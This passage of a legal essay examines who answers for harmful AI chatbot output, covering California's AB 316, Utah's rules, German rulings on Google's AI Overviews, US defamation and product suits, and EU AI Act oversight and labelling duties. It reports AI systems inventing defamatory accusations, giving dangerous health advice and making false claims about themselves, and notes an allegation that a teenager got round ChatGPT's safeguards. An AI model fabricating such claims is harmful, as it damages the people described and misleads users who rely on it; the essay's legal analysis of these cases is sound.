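The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of the bill, cites Air Canada's case as an attempt at this defence but finds no defendant who had succeeded with it, so the law was a precaution. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that judges might read it as excluding all evidence about how an AI behaved. The final text meets that objection by allowing defendants to present evidence about causation, foreseeability and comparative fault, meaning each party's share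 of the blame for the harm.

If the water company were in California and the parent sued over the baby's bottle, the company could no longer argue that the chatbot had acted by itself. It could still argue that the baby caught the infection elsewhere, that nobody could have foreseen such an error, or that the provider had concealed a known fault. The parent would still have to prove every element of the claim. One of the bill's supporters, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, said the bill would not make such cases easier to prove.

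Foreseeability is the most important remaining argument. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) raises the same problem as Matthias, that nobody may be able to foresee what a learning system does, and warns that courts may struggle to apply the usual rules. A company could therefore restate the forbidden defence, "the AI did it", as "nobody could have predicted this". How much the law achieves will depend on how precisely courts expect a company to have foreseen the error. If it is enough that the water company could foresee some wrong answers about contaminated water, it will not have this excuse.

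Utah had already barred a similar excuse in 2024. Under a provision of the Utah Code (2024), a business accused of breaking certain consumer-protection laws cannot defend itself by arguing that generative AI "made the violative statement". The rule, now in the Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is narrower than California's because it covers only the statutes that the state's consumer-protection division enforces. But it is stricter about what a chatbot says, because it explicitly covers statements made by AI.

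The same chapter of the Utah code requires a business to tell customers they are dealing with an AI if they clearly ask. A business whose chatbot identifies itself as an AI throughout the conversation is safe from penalties for breaking that disclosure rule. That protection does not cover false claims the chatbot makes about a product. The Utah Legislature's *Identity Protection Modifications* (2026) extended the ban on blaming the technology to libel and slander, effective 6 May 2026.

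Under UNCITRAL's 2024 law, which has the most general version of this rule, a party does not escape the consequences of breaking a legal rule just because it used an automated system, unless another law provides otherwise. UNCITRAL considered requiring the operator to make sure the system obeyed the law, but dropped the idea because the operator may be an outside firm that is not a party to the contract.

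### Treating the chatbot as an agent

*If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) argues more broadly that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it. A Munich court's ruling against Google over its AI search summaries prompted the essay. A company is liable for the errors of writers it hires and is bound by contracts its representatives sign in its name. Schneier and Sanders see no reason the result should differ when software does the same work.

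They worry mainly that companies would have a second reason to replace staff with AI, which is often cheaper than an employee, if using it also excused them from responsibility for its mistakes. They also think it makes no sense to let a company honour its chatbot's statements when that suits it and disown the rest. Air Canada, for example, would presumably have kept the fare if the chatbot had persuaded Moffatt to buy a more expensive ticket.

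The comparison with employees works well as an argument about who should bear the loss, but applying agency law itself to software has problems. Desai and Riedl point out that legal agency is a relationship between two persons, in which one agrees to act for the other and under the other's control. Employers manage human agents with incentives and penalties, which Desai and Riedl think are the wrong tools for software. They would use agency law as a list of harms to avoid, then look for technical ways to prevent them. One way is to restrict what an AI can do through APIs, the interfaces programs use to send each other requests. For example, a booking system that accepts only listed prices will reject a sale at half price, even if the chatbot has offered it.

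Such restrictions stop actions better than they stop statements. The booking system can reject the order, but the customer has already read the offer. The chatbot's advice about the baby's bottle could do harm without any other program acting on it.

Agency law would also give companies a new argument. A principal is not normally bound by what an agent does without real or apparent authority, so an airline could say that it never authorised its chatbot to change the refund policy. The airline would probably lose, because customers may rely on the authority a company appears to have given. The question of authority did not arise in *Moffatt*, where the chatbot was part of a website, or in Hamm, where it was a technical means of communication. Treating the chatbot as the company's tool gives customers the result that Schneier and Sanders want and leaves less to dispute.

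### Small firms and rented models

These rules may seem harsh on a small business. A dental practice with four staff that rents a chatbot, for example, cannot inspect the model's training data or retrain it, and the provider may replace the model with a new version overnight. UNCITRAL acknowledges that users often have little control over how such systems are programmed and operated. If the chatbot tells a patient to take a dangerous dose of a painkiller, the dentist may have had no way to find the fault.

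The dentist did control what the chatbot was for. The practice could have limited it to opening hours and appointments, and made it refer every medical question to a member of staff. Aesthetify, too, needed only an instruction and a filter, which it added after the association had identified the error. Nobody can write a filter for every false answer in advance, but a business that cannot test a chatbot's medical advice can still decide not to offer any. The patient had even less control than the dentist and did not choose the chatbot's provider.

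This reply justifies holding the practice responsible to the patient, but it does not show that the practice should ultimately bear the whole cost. The practice can pass some of it on in several ways.

The practice's most direct protection is its contract with the provider. Mondaq's *California eliminates the autonomous AI defense* advises companies to investigate vendors, document how they deploy an AI and allocate responsibility clearly in their contracts. A provider might promise, for instance, to reimburse the practice for claims that arise from faults in the model. A hospital group can negotiate for such a promise, but a practice with four staff will usually have to accept the provider's standard terms. If those terms limit the provider's liability to a few months' fees, the promise will cover little of the claim after a serious injury.

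The practice can also take legal action against the provider if the contract allows it. UNCITRAL's 2024 law does not affect such claims. California's statute covers both developers and users of AI, and a practice there could present evidence of the provider's share of the fault. The practice would need to know what went wrong inside a system it cannot inspect, so it has good reason to insist on access to records before signing the contract.

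Insurance can cover some of what remains. Suppose 1,000 practices each have a one per cent chance a year of facing a €50,000 claim over a chatbot's advice. The average cost is €500 per practice, so an insurer could offer cover for perhaps €700, and no practice would have to fear ruin. The insurer could also require precautions, such as blocking questions about doses. But this calculation assumes the errors are largely independent. If all 1,000 practices rent the same model and an update makes it misstate the same dose, the claims may arrive together. A hundred claims would cost €5 million, while premiums would bring in only €700,000. The insurer would then need to recover money from the model's provider, which could have prevented the error most cheaply.

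Insurance also cannot fulfil a duty to stop. Under an order like the one in Hamm, the practice would have to correct the chatbot or switch it off. If the provider would not help correct it, the dentist would have to switch it off and return to handling enquiries by phone.

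## Who answers for what a public chatbot or AI search says

Someone who asks ChatGPT a question, or reads the AI summary above Google's search results, deals directly with the provider, which developed the system, runs it and publishes its output under its own brand. There is no other business, such as a water company or dentist, that chose to put the chatbot on its website and can answer for it. The provider may still argue that the words are not its own because it only passes on what others have written.

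A false answer can harm the user who acts on it, as the parent did with the baby's bottle. It can also harm the person it describes, who may never have used the system or agreed to its terms. Most rulings so far concern people and companies that an AI described falsely to strangers.

### Author or intermediary

The law in many countries is stricter with those who make a statement than with those who help others find it. A newspaper answers for its articles, but a search engine that links to a libellous website often doesn't have to act until it learns of the libel. According to the German law firm SKW Schwarz, a provider whose AI output counts as its own statement is in principle liable as if it had written the text.

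The argument for treating the provider as the author is that its system composed the answer. The provider also chose to offer such answers, profits from them, and is the only one who can stop an error from reaching other people who ask. If the AI invented a claim, there is no website owner to complain to, because no website contained it.

The law firm Grünecker sets out the opposing case in *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026). The system composes a new answer each time from the user's question and other people's websites, and search engines have always selected and arranged information automatically. Grünecker warns that if every answer counted as the provider's own statement, providers would have an incentive to restrict their systems' answers too much. Suppose people ask an AI about 100 companies they suspect of fraud, and it wrongly accuses five honest ones. A provider that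 cannot tell which five answers are wrong might block all 100, and customers of the real fraudsters would lose a useful warning.

That is a serious drawback, but it depends on what the provider has to do. A provider that must correct an answer after a complaint has much less reason to block everything than one that must pay damages for every error. Grünecker also cites a European code of practice on the transparency of AI-generated content, which does not treat providers as having authored everything their models produce. This is weak support, since a code about transparency need not settle who is liable for a false statement.

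Defenders of the intermediary view also say that users can check an answer, especially when it comes with links. This argument has some merit when the user is at risk. But users' ability to check does little to protect a company that the AI has accused of fraud, because the company cannot make potential customers check the answer before they take their business elsewhere.

### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

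In January 2026, Google's AI Overview, the summary above the ordinary search results, stated that the German online bookshop Verlagshaus24 was known for dubious business practices. The search had combined the shop's name with "Betrugsmasche" (scam), a word that Google's own autocomplete suggested. The overview began with "Yes", listed supposed signs of the scam, such as luring customers into subscriptions without their knowledge, and advised readers what to do. The AI had apparently confused the shop with other businesses. The first source it linked was a law firm's warning that did not mention the shop or its owner.

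The publishing house that runs the shop, together with a subsidiary, emailed a complaint to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form. They filled in the form, and three weeks later Google asked for more information. A search on 10 February still produced a similar text. Later overviews included a warning not to confuse the company with the dubious one.

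On 28 May a Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), provisionally ordered Google to stop making most of these claims. German law requires anyone who directly causes an unlawful disturbance to stop it, even if they were not at fault. Google argued that it was at most an indirect contributor, which would have meant it had to act only after someone notified it of an obvious violation. The court disagreed because it regarded the overviews as Google's own statements.

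One reason was that the overview answered the question in its own words, arranged the material under its own headings and ended with advice, rather than just listing or quoting websites. Google had introduced the AI and offered it to the public, and the court considered that only Google could influence that offer and the algorithms behind it.

Google controlled the system, but nobody there controlled the particular sentence, and on Matthias's view this would count against blaming anyone for it. The court, however, only had to identify the party that could stop the disturbance, so it did not need to find anyone to blame.

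The court gave more weight to the fact that the overview contained claims found on none of the linked pages, including that the publishers were connected with the dubious businesses and frequently switched names. A list of search results could not have contained these accusations.

Google relied on two earlier judgments of Germany's Federal Court of Justice. In 2018 that court ruled that search engines have no general duty to check the pages they find, because people could not use the internet without search engines and search engine operators usually have no contact with the people who wrote the pages. LG München I replied that people can navigate the internet with links alone, so AI summaries are only a convenience. Google could also check a summary without contacting anyone, by comparing it with the pages it was based on.

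In the other judgment, from 2013, the Federal Court of Justice held Google responsible in principle for the search terms its autocomplete suggested, though normally only after Google learned of a possible violation. The Munich dispute was about a complete answer, which goes further than suggesting a word for the user's question.

Google also argued that users know they must not trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The court accepted that this might be true, but held that people do not escape liability for a false statement just because readers could find out it is false. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper headlines, which many people read without turning to the article. The overview made sense on its own and contained no warning that it might be unreliable, so readers had no reason to check. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to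 open every link. A prominent warning might therefore have weakened one part of the court's reasoning, but it would also have made the overview less attractive to users.

Finally, the court considered what the victims could do if Google had to act only on obvious violations. They could not sue the website owners, who had never made the accusations, and they could not force Google to act if proving an accusation false required a careful comparison of sources. This is a good argument for making Google investigate complaints properly, but a weaker one for making it responsible before anyone complains, since a duty to investigate every complaint would also give the victims a remedy. The court left open whether Google's duty to check might begin only with a complaint, because the publishers had complained twice. Grünecker expects this part of the ruling to matter more to search companies than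 the question of authorship.

### What the injunction settles

The publishers had asked for an injunction ordering Google to stop making the claims, not for compensation. German law normally allows damages for harm to a company's reputation only where there was intent or negligence, so the ruling does not mean that Google must pay whenever an overview is wrong. But if Google repeats the claims, the court can fine it up to €250,000 for each breach.

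The unpredictability of the AI counted against Google. Google argued that the original text no longer appeared, so there was no danger of repetition. But it had not signed a promise to pay a penalty if the claims returned, and by its own account it could not rule out that its algorithms would produce them again. In an injunction case, unpredictability is therefore a reason to keep the people behind a machine under an order, although it is a reason to excuse them in debates about responsibility gaps.

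The publishers lost on two points. The overview had linked them with a debt-collection business. The court did not consider this claim damaging enough to make Google prove it was true, and the publishers had not shown it was false. The court also refused to prohibit another allegation they objected to, because it appeared nowhere in the text and was at most a conclusion that readers might draw.

Connor reported in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (2026) that Google intended to appeal. The ruling was not final in June 2026, and there was no public report of an appeal decision by early December.

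### The Berlin ruling on perfume imitations

Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court took the opposite view of the same feature. The applicant in LG Berlin II (2026) belonged to a perfume group. When users asked Google for "Duftzwillinge" (cheap perfumes that imitate famous ones), AI Overviews and the chat-like AI Mode named imitations of the group's brands and linked to their sellers. The applicant wanted Google to stop using its trademarks this way.

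The court refused. Under European trademark law, a company uses a trademark only if it has some control over the use and the mark appears in its own commercial communication. The court found that Google met neither condition. In its view, a reasonably attentive user understands that the AI is summarising other people's websites and does not expect Google to create its own content. The court also thought that Google did not steer the answers, which depended on what others had published and how well it matched the question. Nothing suggested that the AI favoured Google's advertisers, and the advertisements that sometimes appeared above the text did not change the court's conclusion. A separate unfair competition claim failed because a search engine and a perfume company do not compete.

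The different legal claims explain much of the difference in outcome. In Berlin, Google could win by showing that it was not promoting perfume. That defense would not have helped in Munich, where the question was whether Google had made a false statement about someone. The facts also differed. The websites in the Berlin case did compare the famous perfumes with imitations, while the central accusation in Munich did not come from any website.

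But the courts also disagreed about matters that do not depend on the type of claim. The Munich court found that Google alone had influence over the algorithms, while the Berlin court found that Google had no decisive influence on the content. They also differed on whether users take an overview to be Google's own statement. Both courts judged this mainly from how the page looked, and neither relied on a survey of users.

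The courts' disagreement is partly about whether Google has to influence a single answer or the system that produces it. The Berlin court's description fits a single answer, since Google does not choose which perfume the AI will name. But Google does decide how the AI selects sources, how closely the text must follow them and when no overview should appear, so the Munich court's description fits the system. The system matters more for deciding who can prevent errors.

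Even if the Berlin court is right about what users believe, Google may still be responsible for what its overviews say. A summary is itself a claim that its sources contain what it reports. A person who says "a law firm has warned about this bookshop" has said something false if the law firm warned about a different business. Readers who trust the overview to be a faithful summary will believe the accusation more readily because they think a law firm made it. In *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*, Bonk (2026) mentions a study that found that AI Overviews regularly contain facts that their cited sources do not support.

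This suggests that the provider should answer for whether the summary is faithful, and the website for whether what it published is true. Google would then be responsible in the Munich case but not the Berlin one. The Munich court went further and held Google responsible even for accusations that may have come from customers' reviews, because the AI had turned scattered complaints into general statements about the company. That seems right where the AI drops the context, for example by turning "one reviewer could not reach them by telephone" into "they cannot be reached by telephone".

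German courts had begun to deal with such cases the previous autumn. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, reports that a Frankfurt court accepted in principle on 10 September 2025 that a company could be liable for such output under competition law. On 23 September a Hamburg court applied personality rights, which protect reputation, to a false claim made up by xAI's Grok. Because Grok is a chatbot, there was no list of search results to compare the claim with. Vetrugno sees these decisions, together with Munich and the Hamm ruling on Aesthetify's chatbot, as converging. That view is fair when an AI has invented something, but Vetrugno's list leaves out Berlin.

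### Defamation suits in the United States

American law makes such claims harder because it usually requires proof of fault. A public figure who sues for defamation must prove "actual malice", which means the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. If the defendant is an organisation, the claimant must show this state of mind in the people responsible for the publication. With a chatbot, perhaps nobody knew the statement existed until a user read it.

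ChatGPT told a journalist that a lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement, which was untrue. Walters sued OpenAI, and a Georgia court decided the case, *Walters v. OpenAI*, in May 2025. The court asked whether a reasonable reader would have been misled in the circumstances and whether the journalist actually believed the claim. Walters lost on both points. Among later rulings, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, by the Delaware judge Adams (2026), gives the fullest account of the case.

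He also failed to prove actual malice. He argued that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing it sometimes made things up. The court wanted evidence that someone at OpenAI could have known this particular answer would probably be false, and there was none. OpenAI had also shown that it warned users about errors.

The result is easy to defend on the facts, since the only known reader was not deceived. The reasoning about knowledge is more troubling for future victims. Under it, a company that knows its system will defame some people, but never knows which ones, would not be liable to any who are public figures. Warnings make the problem worse because they are addressed to users. A notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes helps a person the chatbot accuses of embezzlement only if it stops readers from believing the accusation.

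A company that did not know its AI was making false statements about someone can learn this from a complaint. The filmmaker and activist Robby Starbuck sued Google over 22 statements that its AI tools allegedly made about him between August and October 2025, including false accusations of sexual assault and a criminal record. Google did not argue that any of them was true. Starbuck had publicly complained about earlier falsehoods in 2023 and 2024, and Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025. The first statement in the lawsuit dates from 14 August.

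On 24 July 2026 Adams refused to dismiss the case. The judge found it possible that the letters identified the same falsehoods and reached the people who could have corrected them, and that these people did nothing. Google relied on *Walters* and on its own warnings to users, but the Georgia court in that case had seen evidence of what users were shown, and the Delaware court had none yet.

This was a low bar, because at this stage a Delaware court asks only whether the claim could conceivably succeed, and Google had agreed to assume for the purposes of its motion that an AI's output can be defamatory. Some of Starbuck's allegations also rest on the AI's output about itself, which supposedly included statements that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and that Google had deliberately biased it against people like him. Adams allowed both allegations for now. These statements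 are poor evidence, because a chatbot that produces false criminal convictions can just as easily produce false statements about itself. The letters are a much better basis for the case.

*Wolf River Electric v. Google* may test the law more directly. Deccan Herald's *Who pays when AI is wrong* reports that the company, a solar contractor in Minnesota, noticed an unusual number of cancelled contracts in late 2024. Former customers said they had read on Google that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales. There had never been such a lawsuit. According to the company's complaint, none of the pages Google's AI cited mentioned one.

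According to the complaint, one customer cancelled a $150,000 contract even after the chief executive had assured them that the information was false. If that is accurate, victims cannot rely much on readers' ability to check. The company claims it lost $24.7 million in 2024 and later put its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes the case as considerably stronger than some earlier ones, because the company has evidence of financial loss and does not seem to be a public figure. Claimants who are not public figures can often win by proving negligence, which is much easier than proving actual malice.

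No trial court had decided by January 2026 whether Google was liable. Google had tried to move the case to federal court but missed the 30-day deadline, and in the latest reported step, on 9 January, a federal judge sent it back to Minnesota's state courts.

According to Stanger and Schneier, Google defended itself in Minnesota by saying that its system merely summarised the web. This resembles the argument behind Section 230, a US federal law that generally protects online services from liability for what other people post. But if the AI invented a claim, nobody else wrote it. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You* (2026), a discussion with the law professor Eugene Volokh, explains why Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content. If courts agree, American providers will have to argue that they were not at fault, that they warned users, or that the constitutional protection of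 free speech applies.

### Whether anyone is speaking

The First Amendment limits what the US government may do to speakers, whereas product-liability law can make a manufacturer pay for a dangerous defect regardless of what anyone at the company believed. So it matters a great deal whether a court treats a chatbot's output as speech or as part of a product.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had talked with its chatbot for months, killed himself. The company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case. It argued that users had a First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's words, and that product-liability law did not apply because Character.AI was a service. Stanger and Schneier report that Judge Anne Conway accepted neither argument in May 2025. Her ruling let the claims proceed but did not decide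 whether the company had caused the boy's death.

OpenAI also pleaded the First Amendment when the parents of a 16-year-old sued over his suicide. In the same filing, it argued that it offered ChatGPT "as is", with no promise of accuracy, and that the boy had got round its safeguards. In Colorado, xAI told a federal court that every choice in building Grok was an expressive act and that Grok's outputs were protected speech.

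Stanger and Schneier are right that a company's claim to free speech fits badly with its disclaimers. But a company can claim free speech and still accept liability, just as newspapers have strong speech rights and still pay for libel. A provider that calls an AI's words its own speech should expect courts to hold it responsible for them. Google has already gone some way towards making that claim, since it has told American courts for two decades that its search results are its own opinion.

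Justice Amy Coney Barrett of the US Supreme Court raised a more basic doubt in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about state laws on how social media platforms moderate and arrange posts. In a separate opinion, she asked whether any human with First Amendment rights has made an expressive choice if a platform's owners hand those decisions to an AI tool. The Court considered a platform's selection of posts protected when it carries out the platform's own editorial standards, but did not address algorithms that respond only to users' preferences.

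Whether an AI's decisions to remove posts express the views of a platform's owners probably depends on how much the owners decide first. If they define what counts as a threat and have an AI remove posts that fit the definition, the choice about threats is theirs, even if no employee sees the posts. If they tell it only to remove whatever is "harmful", the AI also has to interpret the rule, so it is harder to say that its decisions express their views. The owners would still be responsible for giving it the task.

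In the Munich judgment, LG München I took a middle position between full protection and none. It accepted that Google could in principle invoke freedom of opinion, which in Germany also covers unfounded or exaggerated opinions. But it gave this right little weight because an algorithm had produced the overview's assessment of the bookshop, which did not express a conviction that anyone at Google held. The court saw the AI feature mainly as a business activity.

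There is a good reason to give chatbot output some free-speech protection. Suppose a government ordered providers to stop their chatbots from discussing a minister's corruption. The order might not silence any speaker at the company, since no employee had written the missing answers, but it would restrict what citizens can learn. Character.AI's argument about users' rights is stronger in such a case than in a lawsuit over a child's death. A right to receive information limits what governments can suppress, but it does not have to shield providers from liability for harm.

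### When a user adopts the words

Stanger and Schneier would hold an AI's builder or deployer responsible for its output unless a human has adopted it. They regard words that nobody chose as a product, for which the company that built the model should answer. The rule fits both the Munich and Wolf River cases, because no one at Google had approved the accusations and their readers were only looking for information.

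They would also treat a feed that ranks posts to keep people watching as the platform's own conduct, because they do not think predicted engagement is an editorial standard. A platform would then answer for spreading a false post widely, even though it did not write the post. They make a more modest proposal to require labels on machine-generated political messages. Voters can learn from a label that no person chose the words, but they will still need to know who sent the message.

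The exception for adoption causes the most trouble with public chatbots. Suppose a journalist asks a chatbot about a local councillor, copies its false accusation of bribery into an article and publishes it under her own name. She has adopted the accusation and should answer for the article. But if her adoption released the chatbot's provider, the councillor would have no claim against the company whose system made up the accusation, even while the chatbot repeated it to other people. The journalist could not correct the chatbot by retracting her article.

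It would be better if adopting a chatbot's statement made a person responsible without releasing the provider. The journalist would answer for what she published, and the provider for what its system told her and everyone else who asked. A court could still give her most of the blame for the harm from the article, especially if she never opened a page the chatbot had linked to that showed the accusation was false.

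## What the law requires of human oversight

The courts in these cases had to decide who should answer for harm an AI's words had already done. Other laws are meant to put a person in a position to prevent such harm. Lawyers call this human oversight, meaning arrangements that let someone understand, check, correct or stop an AI system. Oversight makes accountability fairer, because people who have to answer for a message should have had a way to stop it. The water company's reviewer had the job of overseer but lacked the time and information to do it.

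A court or legislature can hold someone accountable without requiring human oversight. The Munich court held Google responsible for its AI Overviews but, as Grünecker points out, did not impose a general duty to monitor them. *Accountable AI* (Constantino, 2025) describes an older example from Australia. In 2016 the government introduced Robodebt, a system that compared benefit records with annual tax data to identify overpayments. The system miscalculated, no official checked the debts, and people who could not prove a debt wrong were left with it. The Federal Court found Robodebt unlawful in November 2019, and the government had to return the money.

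A law could also do the reverse, requiring a company to employ someone who watches its chatbot's messages and can stop them, yet giving a misled customer no way to demand an explanation or compensation. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that contains Europe's main oversight duties for AI, comes close to this from the customer's point of view. Regulators can fine a company that neglects its duties, but the Act gives the people harmed no right to compensation, so they have to rely on other laws.

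### What overseers of high-risk AI must be able to do

The Act's strictest oversight duties cover high-risk systems, which include AI for screening job applicants and assessing credit. Article 14 requires the provider to design such a system so that its overseers can understand its abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. Overseers must also be able to reject or reverse an output, interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. How extensive these measures must be depends on the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting.

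Article 26 also requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them in it. If these rules had applied to the water company, it would have needed a reviewer who knew enough to question the line about jug filters and had learned what kinds of mistake the AI makes. The reviewer would also have needed the authority to hold the notice back while the communications manager was waiting to send it, rather than only to object to an error.

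Constantino argues that the oversight rules have to govern both developers and deployers, since applying them to only one would defeat their purpose, though he expects some lawyers to read Article 14 as binding developers alone. His argument is convincing, because the developer has to build the stop button and the deployer has to let trained staff use it. He also notes that the Act never defines accountability, although one of its recitals refers to ethics guidelines that call for ways to ensure responsibility for what AI systems do. Even if both parties comply, the overseer may miss an error, and experiments on reviewers give little reason for confidence that they will catch it.

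These articles apply to few communication tools. The high-risk list includes AI used as a safety component in the water supply, such as a system for monitoring pressure, but probably not software for writing to customers. It also includes systems that target job advertisements and systems designed to influence how people vote, provided that voters see their output directly. It does not include ordinary email assistants, customer-service chatbots or programs that draft press releases. Even in a listed field such as employment, a tool can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it only improves the wording of something a person has already written.

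Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July. According to a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

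### A human decision about a person or a post

Two other EU laws already give people some access to a human. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation can still automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Where it relies on a contract or consent, the person can insist on human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

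Article 22 covers decisions, not the messages that announce them. If a bank's AI refuses someone a loan and writes the refusal letter, the applicant can invoke Article 22 against the refusal. But if a bank employee considered and refused the application, and the AI then wrote a letter giving the wrong reasons, the applicant could not invoke Article 22, because a human made the decision. The parent who asked about the baby's bottle could not invoke it either. The chatbot's answer put a child's health at risk, but the company had not made a decision about the parent.

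The word "solely" gives companies a reason to add a person who approves everything. European data-protection authorities have tried to prevent this by advising that token involvement does not count, and that the person needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score could itself be an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on it, even though the lender formally decided whether to grant the loan.

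The Digital Services Act (DSA) allows an online platform to delete a user's post, make it less visible or suspend its author without involving a human. If the author complains, Article 20(6) requires the platform to decide the complaint under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and not solely by automated means. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up. Small platforms are generally exempt from these requirements.

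Supervision can be very distant. Suppose an AI resolves 5,000 complaints a day and one employee reads 50 of them to check that it is working well. An author whose complaint was not among the 50 has received only a second automated decision, which the article is meant to rule out, even though the platform could say that staff supervise the process. The article is better read as requiring a person to play some part in deciding each complaint.

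The DSA also combines oversight with accountability. The platform has to give the author reasons for its decision on the complaint and explain how to take the dispute to an independent body. The author can therefore challenge a careless reviewer, which Article 14 of the AI Act alone would not make possible. But human review comes late. If a platform wrongly deletes a post about an election, restoring it after the vote does little good. Authors who never complain get no human review.

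### When a publisher can leave out the AI label

Article 50(4) of the AI Act covers much more everyday communication than the high-risk rules do, and it has applied since 2 August 2026. The Omnibus gave some providers until 2 December, but only for a separate duty to put machine-readable marks in AI output. Under Article 50(4), an organisation that publishes AI-generated or AI-altered text "with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest" must disclose the AI's role. It does not have to do so if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility, meaning legal responsibility for publishing it. Some law enforcement uses are also exempt.

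The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the Commission's interpretation of these terms, though only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret them authoritatively. A text is published if a fairly large and indeterminate number of unrelated people can read it, and matters of public interest include public health and consumer safety. The rule would therefore cover a contamination notice on the water company's website, but not the employee's email to one customer, which is private correspondence, or the chatbot's answer about the baby's bottle, which only the parent could see.

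The duty to label falls on the deployer, which the European Commission takes to be whoever decides whether and how to use the AI. The reviewer is not a separate deployer, because employees act under the water company's instructions. If the company commissioned the notice from an agency and had no say in whether the agency used AI, the agency would be the deployer, even if the company's customers had never heard of it. The law firm Stephenson Harwood, in its *EU AI Act update*, advises companies to review their contracts with agencies, journalists and distributors so that the duty to label stays with whoever makes the decisions.

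For human review, the Commission requires one or more people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement to deliberately examine the substance of the text and at least check its facts. Editorial control means that someone, such as an editor-in-chief, has and uses the power to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds. It is not enough to correct the grammar, have an editorial policy, run the text through a second AI or give it a cursory approval.

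The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), written by independent experts, focuses more on procedure. Organisations that sign it and want to use the exception must have a policy for reviewing texts before publication. They must give the name, role and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility, and outline their review staff and procedures. They do not have to document the review of each text. Media companies already bound by editorial standards can use their existing procedures, so what counts as review for them depends largely on press codes.

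Signing the Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission, about 190 companies and organisations had signed by the end of July 2026. The Commission has accepted the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, while organisations that have not signed must show that their own measures are adequate. Garina (2026) cautions in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that signing does not guarantee compliance, because national authorities will still judge whether an organisation has met the Act's requirements.

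### Four versions of the contamination notice

Suppose the water company is in the EU and its AI posts the contamination notice on the company's website before anybody has read it. The company must label the notice. Once it does, it has complied with Article 50(4), even though the notice still gives dangerous advice about jug filters. According to the Code, the label is meant to inform people of the AI's role, not of whether they can trust the content, so a customer who sees it still doesn't know whether to boil the water.

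In another version of the story, an employee skims the notice, corrects a comma and approves it. The company still has to add the label, because the employee did not examine the substance. The reviewer in the original story was more careful, but the company would probably still have to add the label, because reading the notice without the health advice would not meet the Commission's minimum.

If a health specialist compares the notice with the official advice, removes the line about filters and approves the rest, the company can publish it without a label. This assumes that the company accepts editorial responsibility and that people can easily find its contact details. The Commission gives a similar example of an official approving AI-generated public safety warnings before they go out. The exception depends on the review, not on whether the text is correct, so it would still apply if the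 specialist checked carefully but missed another mistake.

The company can easily lose the exception afterwards. If the communications manager has the AI shorten the approved notice to fit on a phone screen, the Commission treats the result as AI-generated again, and somebody has to review the new version or label it. Shortening can introduce a dangerous error, for example by turning "boil filtered water before drinking" into "drink filtered water". If the AI translates the notice into Polish, somebody again has to review or label it, and a reviewer would need to read Polish and know the health advice.

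In the last version, an ad-funded website about local water quality posts an AI-written article on the contamination. A retired chemist has checked every fact, but the site gives no name, address or other way to identify who runs it. The article needs a label because the Act requires editorial responsibility as well as review, and the Commission wants the public to be able to find out who holds that responsibility.

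The website's owner could dispute this, because the Act requires that someone hold editorial responsibility but does not state that the public must know who. An anonymous owner might say that they would be legally responsible if anyone sued, and that a court could order the site's hosting company to identify them. But the Commission's reading is better for readers. A customer who fell ill after following the article could not question someone they could not find, and few people would go to court just to learn whom to complain to.

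The skimmed notice and the chemist's article would carry the same label, although the notice is much more likely to be wrong. Readers therefore cannot treat the label as a warning about quality. The chemist's article would be labelled because nobody has publicly agreed to answer for it, but a reader could not know that.

### Messages to patients in California

A California law, AB 3030, has a similar rule for health care. Since January 2025, hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about their health have had to include a disclaimer that AI generated the message and explain how the patient can reach a human. Neither requirement applies if a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" the message. The law doesn't cover messages about appointments or bills.

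AB 3030 covers private messages, which Article 50(4) leaves out. This makes sense in medicine, because a wrong dose in a letter to one patient can be as harmful as a wrong line in a public notice. AB 3030 is also more specific about who must review the message. But it does not define "reviewed", and it does not include the Commission's minimum, which is to check the facts. A doctor who compares an AI's letter with the patient's records has clearly met the condition, but it is less clear whether a doctor who reads 40 such letters in 20 minutes has.

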